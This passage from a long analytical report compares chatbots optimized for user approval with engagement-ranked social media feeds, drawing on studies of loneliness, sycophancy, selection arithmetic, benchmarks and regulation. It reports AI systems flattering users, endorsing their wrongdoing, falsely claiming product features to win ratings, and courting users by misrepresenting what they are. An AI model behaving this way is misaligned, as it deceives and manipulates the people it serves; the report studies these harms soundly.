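Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 27.7. At the end of the study, those who had spent more time were lonelier, saw less of other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores on each measure. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness (on a 1–4 scale) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a 1–5 scale). If these coefficients are per minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, ten more minutes a day was associated with a loneliness score 0.3 points higher and a dependence score 1 point higher.

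But people chose how much longer than five minutes to talk. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, and she becomes lonelier and begins talking to ChatGPT in the evenings. She will appear in the data as a heavy user whose loneliness increased, although ChatGPT did not cause the increase. Researchers can't detect this from her loneliness at the start of the study, because her partner had not left yet.

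People randomly assigned to the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. At equal amounts of use, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This is evidence that a more engaging product need not be worse for its users. But comparing the groups at equal amounts of use leaves out any effect of the extra talking the voice caused, so the result doesn't show whether adding the voice would do users good overall.

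OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the experiment together with *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). *Early methods* notes that a few participants used ChatGPT far longer than the experiment required, and that they were more likely to end with lower emotional well-being than they began with. It warns that any harm is likely to affect only a small group and may not be visible in platform-wide averages.

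### Users who notice flattery and users who want it

Flattery might lose a company users in the long run if people eventually recognize it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, describe users who did. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users had become suspicious because ChatGPT gave every question the same praise. One deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered compliments. Many wrote that they trusted ChatGPT less as a result.

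These posts do not show how many people left ChatGPT, and someone who complains about it on a forum may still use it every day. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study apparently did not tire of an agreeable chatbot within three weeks, since they felt increasingly understood by it. But each conversation started afresh, and the researchers did not ask participants to look for flattery. Someone who plans a business with ChatGPT for months has more chances to catch it praising a bad idea.

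Noshin and colleagues found that other Reddit users wanted the affirmation, and that people who were isolated, had been through trauma or had mental health problems often sought it out as emotional support. They conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In the OpenAI and MIT experiment, people who began with low emotional well-being tended to improve with the expressive voice, although some people who joined during a bad month would have improved anyway.

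For an isolated person, the right comparison may be with having nobody to talk to, rather than with a more balanced chatbot. Support also doesn't have to include agreement. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone separately from its verdict. The verdict changed how right people thought they had been and how willing they were to make up, but a warm tone changed neither. A chatbot could therefore comfort the man who quarrelled with his brother without telling him that he was right.

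Studies of people who call themselves addicted to chatbots can describe what overuse is like, but not how common it is. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 1.4% of the discussion they collected concerned addiction. They found the posts using 73 search terms related to sycophancy, then counted themes using word lists. Someone who uses ChatGPT contentedly for half an hour a week has little reason to write such a post, and someone who can't stop may not want to discuss it in public, so the share of ChatGPT users who are addicted could be much lower or higher than 1.4%.

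### Return and welfare in the same people

None of these studies followed people who were free to stop using a chatbot and recorded both whether they came back and whether they were better off. The table shows what each study measured. It also includes the thirty-day test that Chai ran on its filters:

| Study | Liking | Immediate engagement | Intention to return | Measured return | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
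| Cheng and colleagues, experiments with people | Quality, trust | No | Yes | No | Willingness to repair a conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of chatbot | Reasons for choice | No | Which one to continue with | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Helpfulness, feeling understood | No | Inclination to ask for advice | No | Social satisfaction, well-being |
| De Freitas and colleagues, live chat | Enjoyment | Seconds, messages, words | No | No | No |
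| De Freitas and colleagues, fictional app | No | No | Intention to stop | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Trust, perceived empathy | Minutes per day | No | No | Loneliness, socializing, dependence |
| Chai's filter test | Retry rate | Messages | No | Day 30 | No |

One might try to fill the gap by combining results. If people return to chatbots they like, and the chatbots they like do them harm, it seems to follow that high return is a sign of harm. But two correlations don't determine a third. Let a be the correlation between liking and return, and b the correlation between liking and welfare. The correlation between return and welfare can then be anything between

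ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, the range is −0.95 to 0.75. Return could be a strong sign of either harm or benefit, because people also return for reasons unrelated to liking, such as needing help with their work.

Averages from a single experiment also can't show whether the same people account for two effects. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised the intention to return and lowered the willingness to repair a quarrel, but some participants may have accounted for most of the first effect and others for most of the second. If so, a company that selects for return would mainly be following the wishes of people whose willingness to repair a quarrel had changed little. The researchers have published their data, so others can check how far the two groups overlap.

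Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people come back, because they recorded who dropped out. Of the people with a chatbot, 84.3% completed all twelve conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three versions. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so many would probably have come back to a chatbot they didn't like.

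## Where the comparison between chatbots and feeds holds and where it fails

Since 2025, many critics have argued that chatbot companies are repeating the mistake of social media. Other writers expect chatbots to undo some of the damage that feeds did. The critics are often worried about people who want company or advice from chatbots, while the optimists are often thinking of people who ask about facts and politics.

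### Critics and optimists

Carrigan, in *How will generative AI firms seek to optimise their models*, blames the harm done by social media on algorithms that favoured some kinds of content over others. He thinks a similar strategy increasingly shapes chatbots' personalities, and he took GPT-4o's flattery as an early sign of this trend. In a report published by the radio station WYSU (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, likewise argues that feeds and chatbots both keep people engaged through addictive feedback loops that adapt to what appeals to each person.

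The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, expects chatbots to do much more harm than feeds. He argues that social media changed how people communicate, but AI will also influence how they learn, plan their days, write laws and diagnose diseases. This argument depends on how widely people will use AI, so it could hold even if chatbots were no more sycophantic than a feed.

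Schneier also writes that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that the companies chose to make them so. Yang and colleagues' results count against this, because their three models were already sycophantic before any fine-tuning. A company can still decide how much of this tendency to remove before it releases a model.

By contrast, rhydmedia argues in *Nobody Designed the Catastrophe* that social media platforms did not design the harm their feeds caused, and that people who think they did are about to let it happen again. Facebook's history partly supports this, since the company presented its point system for meaningful interactions as a way to make the feed healthier.

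In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026), one of the optimists, quotes the British philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force". Williams thinks social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models move it back to experts.

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, compares chatbots to American television news in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three similar network programmes. He argues that companies train their models on much the same text, so the models state most of the same facts and often keep stating them even when users don't want to hear them. On X, people ask the chatbot Grok to check each other's posts. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* mentions a user who asked about the false claim that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030.

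### The same arithmetic for posts and replies

A feed and a chatbot with best-of-N selection both take several candidates and show the ones with the highest predicted engagement or approval. If the candidates that people like are slightly less true on average, choosing from more candidates makes the result less true.

Suppose that every candidate has an approval score and a truth score, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A candidate with approval a then has an expected truth of ρa. For the candidate with the highest approval out of N, this gives

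expected truth = ρ · E[max(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)]

With a correlation of −0.2, the results in standard deviations are:

| Candidates (N) | Expected approval of the winner | Expected truth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.03 | −0.21 |
| 16 | +1.77 | −0.35 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | −0.65 |

A correlation of −0.2 between how well liked and how true candidates are is weak. In a random pair, the better-liked candidate is less true only 56% of the time. But the best-liked of 1,000 candidates has an expected truth score below that of about 74% of them.

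The formula is the same for posts and replies, but Chai's filter chose among four draft replies, while Facebook counts more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A feed also shows more than the top-ranked post, and the top 20 of 1,000 posts would average −0.48.

Training a model on approval has a similar effect, even though the finished chatbot writes only one reply. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with a penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of a reply with approval a by e^(a/β), before rescaling. If approval has the distribution assumed above, average approval rises by 1/β and average truth changes by ρ/β. Average truth falls by 0.20 at β = 1, almost as much as with the best of four, and by 0.65 at β = 0.31, as much as with the best of 1,000.

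None of this proves that either system makes people less well informed. If the correlation were +0.2, choosing among more candidates would make the selected one truer by the same amounts. The sign of the correlation can also vary by subject. Best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on only some of Shapira and colleagues' questions, and in the Twitter audit, ranking did worse than a chronological feed only for political tweets.

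Accuracy can also vary much more among the posts in a feed than among a chatbot's drafts. Four drafts by the same model about how to boil an egg hardly differ in truth, but a feed may contain both a weather service's forecast and a hoax about the weather. Suppose that the share of correct claims has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among posts and 4 among drafts. The top-ranked of 1,000 posts would then be 13 points below average in accuracy, and the top-ranked of four drafts less than one point below. With numbers like these, filtering drafts would harm accuracy much less than ranking posts.

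Chatbot and feed companies also use proxies for the same reason, which is that long-term effects are hard to trace to individual replies or posts. Narayanan made this point about posts, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make it about chatbot replies in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. If a woman regrets leaving her job six months after a series of conversations with a chatbot, no one can easily tell which reply contributed to that. Her immediate approval of each reply is much easier to collect.

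### A reply nobody has posted

A chatbot can write a pleasing reply to suit the person asking, whereas a feed can show only what somebody has already posted. In an example Schneier quotes from research by Cheng and colleagues, someone asked a model about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A feed could at most have shown a similar defence written about another couple.

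This makes the problem worse for personal questions. The best evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that the models they tested endorsed users far more often than human advisers did. But they did not compare chatbots with feeds, so nobody knows how much validation the same people would have found by scrolling.

A chatbot's ability to write can also make the problem milder, because it can tell someone kindly that they were wrong, while a feed can't reword an unwelcome post. A company can try to train a model whose honest replies are also the ones people like, which would make the correlation between approval and truth less negative or even positive.

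A user's question also limits what a chatbot can write. Narayanan makes this point about search engines, whose results have to fit the search term, while a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. A chatbot has little room to flatter someone who asks when the post office closes, but a great deal when someone asks, "Should I leave my husband?" Unrequested messages, such as those from OpenAI's Pulse, give the company as much freedom as a feed does.

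### Numbers in a formula and habits in a model

In 2020, Facebook decided it was rewarding reshares too much, so its engineers lowered the weight its ranking formula gave them. A language model's tendency to flatter can't be adjusted this way because it depends on many parameters, which also affect how the model translates, writes code and answers questions about history. OpenAI removed HH, a sycophantic version of its model, within about a day, but only by restoring a whole earlier version, which was also sycophantic.

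The contrast is smaller than it looks, because engineers who can read a weight still don't have full control. Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a post's age, a weight for its type, and a score for the user's closeness to the author. Engineers set the rules for all three by hand. They later used machine learning for most of this work. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over how the ranking affects the platform as a whole.

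A habit learned in training can also appear in replies to messages outside the training data. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with an AI judge, one set of criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained their small model on prompts from two public datasets and tested it on different messages, without showing it the criteria. After 10 training steps, models trained to emphasize values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite criteria. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

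The habit therefore carried over to new messages and was still growing when training stopped. But the researchers had chosen both the values and the test messages to bring out agreement. The experiment does not show that flattery learned in personal advice spreads to other tasks, such as coding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher that comes closer to showing such a spread. It found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate as well as more sycophantic.

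Because the habit is stored in the chatbot's parameters, the company has a harder time seeing the problem and fixing it without side effects. Outsiders, however, may find a chatbot easier to examine than a feed. Cheng and colleagues only had to send requests to the models, whereas Milli and colleagues needed access to volunteers' browsers to examine Twitter's ranking.

Such tests find only what the tester thinks to ask about. Standard tests missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues had produced. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out that tests of single replies can also miss harm that builds up over weeks. Suppose a chatbot tells a man every evening that his colleagues don't appreciate him. Each reply might pass a safety check, but after two months he may have stopped eating lunch with them. The article treats this as the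 same class of harm as a feed that recommends one sad video after another, where each recommendation also looks harmless.

The article also describes an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from chatbot users who had poor outcomes. Over 70% of the messages showed sycophancy, but there was no comparison with people who were doing well, so the analysis does not show that sycophancy caused the outcomes.

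### One model, different answers

Feeds rank posts separately for each user, using a great deal of data. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Most chatbot users, by contrast, share the same model. Matthews bases much of his optimism on this, because a shared model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context.

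However, a shared model can give people opposite answers if it has learned to agree. If one person writes that dogs make better pets than cats and another writes the reverse, an agreeable chatbot tells both that they are right. A single message may be enough to prompt this agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any user profile and found that they agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases on average when a message signalled that the user did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

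Profiles and earlier conversations can also increase inappropriate agreement. A matching profile raised it by 7 percentage points, but by only 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, and by 3.5 points when the conversation reflected the user's life and views. A long technical conversation without a profile slightly reduced agreement. The effect of personalization therefore depends on what the chatbot has stored, and a stored conversation about algebra homework may do no harm.

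For *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss politics with simulated users, covering 61 topics from a large survey of American voters. According to the news site Hvylya, half of these users had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs and half had no background. He concluded that all the chatbots nudge people towards moderate positions closer to expert opinion, even when the chatbots have information about a user's political leanings.

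A rebuttal published by UnHerd criticizes how he calculated this nudge. Burn-Murdoch did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. He took the average of the user's opinion and the chatbot's reply, with a weight of 80% on the user and 20% on the chatbot:

new opinion = 0.8 · user's opinion + 0.2 · chatbot's reply

Suppose opinions range from −10 to 10, and a user at 8 talks to a chatbot whose replies are usually at 1. The formula puts the user's new opinion at 6.6. If the chatbot moves halfway towards the user, to 4.5, the new opinion is 7.3, which still counts as moderation. Even a chatbot that repeats the user's opinion exactly leaves it at 8. The change would count as polarization only if the replies were more extreme than the user's view.

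The test is therefore evidence that the chatbots' replies were more moderate than the views of hardline partisans, even when the chatbots knew whom they were talking to. In this they differ from a feed that favours hostile political posts. The test provides little evidence of how far chatbots change people's views. According to UnHerd, the study that Burn-Murdoch cites for the 20% weight tested models instructed to persuade. In the experiments reported by PsyPost, sycophantic chatbots made real people's political attitudes more extreme, but the researchers had chosen chatbots that agreed with users.

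The problem is milder for factual questions when all users share one model, though personalization can remove some of this advantage. A shared model also makes flattery easier to notice, and HH's users noticed it when they compared screenshots. If a chatbot flattered only people who seemed likely to enjoy it, based on their profiles, they might not notice anything unusual, and other users wouldn't see the flattery at all.

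### Private conversations

The blog post *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* (2026) argues that social media became angry because outrage holds groups together, and that chatbots became flattering because adoration keeps individuals engaged. In *LLMs Are Not Like Social Media*, Szczesny similarly argues that performing for an audience on social media amplifies people's feelings about others, while talking privately with a chatbot amplifies their feelings about themselves.

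The results for companion chatbots partly contradict this. When Pang and colleagues filtered for chatbot replies that users were likely to answer, the filter favoured controversial and perhaps unfriendly ones, even though the conversations had no audience. Conflict can apparently prolong a private conversation too, at least when a company optimizes for further messages rather than approval.

The greater difference is that private replies do not compete for an audience. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that if one post on a feed is 10% more engaging than another, it may end up with a hundred times the reach. Authors use these results to decide what to write next. The essay quotes a former social media producer who described deliberately posting divisive content to attract comments. A chatbot's flattering reply normally goes to one person, and no author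 gains followers by writing it.

Indirect evidence suggests that pursuing engagement harms public debate less in private chats than in feeds. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that its ranking rewarded attacks on opponents, and a private chat has no publisher or party to reward. Some products fall between feeds and private chats. Grok's answers on X have an audience, and people who make characters for Meta's apps may adapt them to what attracts users.

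The privacy of chatbot conversations also makes harm harder to see. BuzzFeed's staff could see which of their posts spread furthest and complain to Facebook. But if a chatbot tells a woman that she doesn't owe her sister an apology, the sister sees only that the woman doesn't call.

Narayanan explains that A/B tests can't measure harm to society as a whole, because it affects the users in both groups. If a feed damages trust in elections, people with the old version suffer too. Private chats partly avoid this problem, since two users in a test rarely influence each other. A company could therefore measure fairly well how a new model affects its users, but it would have to ask their families and friends how it affects them, because the test doesn't include them.

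### Answers people can check

Approval is also a reasonable target for much of the work chatbots do. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a chatbot version optimized for long-term well-being, but they exempt coding, summarizing and looking things up. If a bookkeeper asks for a spreadsheet formula and the totals are wrong, she will notice before the end of the day. She pays for the chatbot because it saves her time, so a compliment on her spreadsheet won't make up for the error.

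Companies can also reward correct answers during training, as OpenAI does alongside user feedback. Feeds have few comparable checks. Narayanan writes that platforms apply the same optimization to entertainment, health information and news, on the principle that the algorithm knows best. For tasks with checkable answers, correctness rewards and paying professional users make the problem milder for chatbots.

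It is doubtful that rewarding a chatbot for verifiable answers improves the rest of its behaviour. When the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 did this, sycophancy rose in five of Yang and colleagues' six comparisons, though only slightly in most of them. These were small models, and a large company might get a different result. But the comparisons provide no evidence that training a model to solve equations correctly makes it more willing to disagree with users about personal matters, such as their marriages.

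Commercial pressure is also weaker where users can't check the answer. In a commentary on Cheng and colleagues' paper, quoted by Neuroscience News, Anat Perry writes that solutions are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives". Matthews is more hopeful, because companies may have to pay large sums to people harmed by sycophantic chatbots. That risk would give companies a reason to prevent the worst cases, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions. It would do less to reduce everyday flattery, since few people will sue because a chatbot took their side in a quarrel.

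## Other targets, tests and legal limits

### What feeds use besides engagement

Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that no large platform has ranked posts by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Stray co-wrote *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) with nine others, after a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and several research institutions.

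The best evidence in the paper concerns quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it. Facebook tested their value with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who go without a feature for a long time. It removed many quality scores from this group's ranking, including those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube found a similar reversal when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the holdout group's.

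Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, so a normal test would probably have counted against both improvements. Ravi Iyer, a co-author and former Meta employee, told Hendrix how hard it is to persuade colleagues that a change that hurts their current numbers will bring benefits in two years.

Platforms also ask users about individual posts. Few people answer, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers. Predictions that weak are poor for judging one post but useful for choosing among many. If predicted and real answers follow a joint normal distribution, the post with the highest prediction out of 1,000 would average 0.65 standard deviations above the mean in real answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts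 partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

In another prompt, Facebook asked users, "would you like to see more posts like this?" According to Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the answers apparently helped raise both retention and many measures of quality, though he gives no figures. He also writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". This is a serious limit on surveys, because readers who believe a false story about a vaccine think they have learned something and will answer accordingly.

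Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless report that users' survey answers about single posts usually agree with measures of quality. One reason is that platforms try out several wordings of a question and look for one whose answers agree with the measures they already have. Former employees say Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way partly reflects the company's judgement, although the answers come from users.

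Negative feedback also improved Facebook's feed. When the company used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users found worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Ratings collected after the outcome

A survey about a post and a thumbs-up on a reply share a weakness: people respond before they know how things turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot becomes more honest if people rate its replies later.

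In their main task, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. During training, a language model plays the shopper, talks to the chatbot and chooses one of the products or none. A simulator, also a language model, then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature. After learning this, the simulated shopper compares the conversation with another one and picks the better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They trained a second chatbot on comparisons made before the simulator revealed anything about the purchase.

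The two kinds of rating estimate the value U of the purchase differently:

immediate rating ≈ E[U, given what the shopper believes after the conversation]

delayed rating ≈ E[U, given what the simulator reveals about the purchase]

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, because the claim changes what the shopper believes. To raise the delayed rating, it has to lead the shopper to a better choice. The simulator may make mistakes, but if it has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't influence those mistakes and gains nothing by lying.

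Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. A person scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television was $800 scored 0.8.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction after the chat (1–5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | Purchase score | Regret rate |
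|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation. An A/B test based on those ratings would have shown no difference, although one chatbot led far more people to regret what they bought.

However, shopping for a single feature is an easy case, and the participants spent no money of their own. To rate advice about a user's quarrel with his brother in this way, a simulator would have to predict whether the brother will forgive him, and an agreeable model might predict whatever suits the user. Training on shopping also did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On a standard test where lower is better, the score went from 0.685 to 0.667 with delayed ratings and to 0.700 with immediate ones. A delayed rating would also miss harm to other people that the user never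 regrets.

### Holdouts that measure welfare

A company with real users can wait to see how a chatbot affects them. It could train two versions that differ in one respect, for example whether thumbs-up clicks count in the reward, and give each to a random group for a year or more. It would record who comes back and survey a random sample from each group about their lives. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, since they may have left because it harmed them or because it solved their problem.

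The length of a test matters. At Facebook, the feed without quality scores still looked better after a month, and OpenAI and MIT's experiment on loneliness lasted 28 days.

Size matters even more. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking by "meaningful social interactions" with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues write that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. With the usual requirements (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is

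n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per group. But suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 1% of its users by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else as they were. The average then falls by only 0.01, and the company would need about 157,000 people per group. Even Facebook's survey would probably have missed harm on that scale.

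One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, for instance, but would find it difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being. A chatbot company could ask similarly narrow questions, such as whether users regret advice they followed or whether they still ask friends for help. It could also survey its heaviest users separately, so that the average doesn't hide their answers.

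### Tests for retention-seeking

A test with fixed prompts produces results within hours and needs no users. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Three of the 14 models also judged the replies.

One of the six categories, user retention, covers attempts to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of its replies to the relevant prompts, GPT-4o in 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest score, in 41%. The average was 77%. All 14 models predate GPT-5, so these scores don't show how current products behave.

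The scores also don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to elicit it. Each model gave one reply per prompt, without the system prompt, memory or long conversation history that a real product would add. The judges may also have been biased. In another category, favouritism towards a company's own products, Google's Gemini rated Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did.

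The largest problem is that the category's name does not match what it measures. Kran and colleagues did not test whether friendly replies bring users back. A chatbot could score 0% and still end every answer with a tempting offer. Some of the warmth that counts against a model may also benefit a lonely user. De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes on companion apps comes closer to testing for retention-seeking, although it did not measure whether users returned either.

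### Sycophancy tests that can block a launch

When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it did not promise tests for sycophancy until after the release.

This kind of test needs a fixed reference point. If a company blocks a new version only when its sycophancy rate is more than two percentage points above the previous version's, five updates in a row can each add two points and pass. Comparing every new version with the same old one would reveal the ten-point increase.

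It also has to include cases in which the user is right. A model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score on a test where users only object to correct answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured two rates:

unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned under pressure ÷ answers that were correct at first

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ answers that were wrong at first

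To apply pressure, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask, "Are you sure?" For evidence, they supplied a reference note, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it abandons 30 of those 60 answers under pressure, its first rate is 50%. If it corrects 24 of its 40 wrong answers after reading the evidence, its second rate is 60%. A good model would have a low first rate and a high second rate.

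Llama 3.1 8B, one of four small open models in the study, began with averages of 70.5% and 60.7%. When the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion, it corrected only 53.9% of its mistakes. The researchers then trained it to keep its answers when challenged. On a fact-checking dataset, this made the model less sycophantic, with yielding down 32.9 percentage points, but much worse at accepting valid corrections, with updating down 53.7 points. Such a chatbot may keep giving last year's train times even after a user shows it the current timetable.

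The same training improved both rates on questions about obscure people and works, so the loss is not inevitable. Training on both kinds of example together also helped, although it still failed to improve both rates in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that both behaviours rely on many of the same internal mechanisms, which may be why they are hard to separate. Larger models might separate them better, but a company can find out only by measuring both in its launch test.

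### A chatbot optimized for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode that would change the target. Users who switched it on would pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

The training would have to account for harm that builds up over many replies, for example when a chatbot tells someone for weeks that a romantic interest who hasn't replied is probably just busy. The method Anderson and colleagues suggest that needs the fewest resources is to reward features of a reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's view. A method that needs more resources is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation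 how it will turn out. The method that needs the most is to collect outcomes over time and favour whole conversations that people regret less.

Any of these requires someone to decide what well-being is. A man who gives up a well-paid job to look after his father may report lower life satisfaction for years and still believe he did the right thing. A chatbot trained to raise life satisfaction would learn to advise against this choice, while one trained to reduce regret might not. Anderson and colleagues mention established questionnaires for life satisfaction and flourishing, but say their proposal doesn't depend on any one philosophical account of a good life.

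Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see the reasons and can switch it off. This deals well with coercion, but less well with the question of who defines a good result, because the user picks the coach while the company still picks the outcomes that the coach's training rewards. But a company that trains for approval, or selects for whether users return, has also decided what counts as a good result. Anderson and colleagues would at least make the company disclose that decision so that others could check the model against it.

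If a well-being mode is voluntary, few people may turn it on, and it would then do little for users as a whole. According to an internal 2021 Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Making a well-being mode the default would reach many more users, including people who never asked to be coached, so the objection that it is paternalistic would be much stronger.

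### Warnings, breaks and design goals in law

Legislators have mostly not regulated the objective itself. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, operators must also give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit content. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis procedure and a notice, at the start and every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human. Neither law prevents a company from choosing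 the model that users return to most.

Breaks can even serve a company that wants people to return. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a feed that sometimes answers a user's request for a post with a suggestion to pause:

dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here λ is how often the user turns to the feed, z is the user's interest, and p is the share of requests that bring a break. Good posts strengthen the habit at rate β, and it fades at rate α. Interest recovers at rate γ, while each post uses some of it up, at rate δ. In the long run, the user turns to the feed at the rate

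λ* = (γ/δ) · [1/(1 − p)] · [1 − α/(β(1 − p))]

With α/β = 0.25 and γ/δ = 1, this gives 0.75 without breaks and 1.00 if half of all requests return a break. The user sees fewer posts (0.50 instead of 0.75) but turns to the feed a third more often. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method only on simulated users built from real data, so the effect of break reminders on chatbot users is still unknown. But the model shows why a company could welcome a duty to suggest breaks and keep optimizing for the same thing.

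Warnings also have limits. Help Net Security describes research in which even a rational user who has been warned can still fall into a delusional spiral with a sycophantic chatbot. For misinformation on feeds, the field study *It's the Algorithm* concluded that researchers and platforms should shift their priorities from informing users to changing the algorithms.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer to regulating the objective. They call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact. The December 2025 draft explicitly barred providers from making either a design goal. Such a ban covers a company's purpose, but not necessarily the metrics it uses. A provider that releases whichever model has the most daily users could argue that its goal is usefulness and that dependence is a side effect. The European Union's AI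 Act also restricts design by banning manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but it does not ban engagement or retention as a target.

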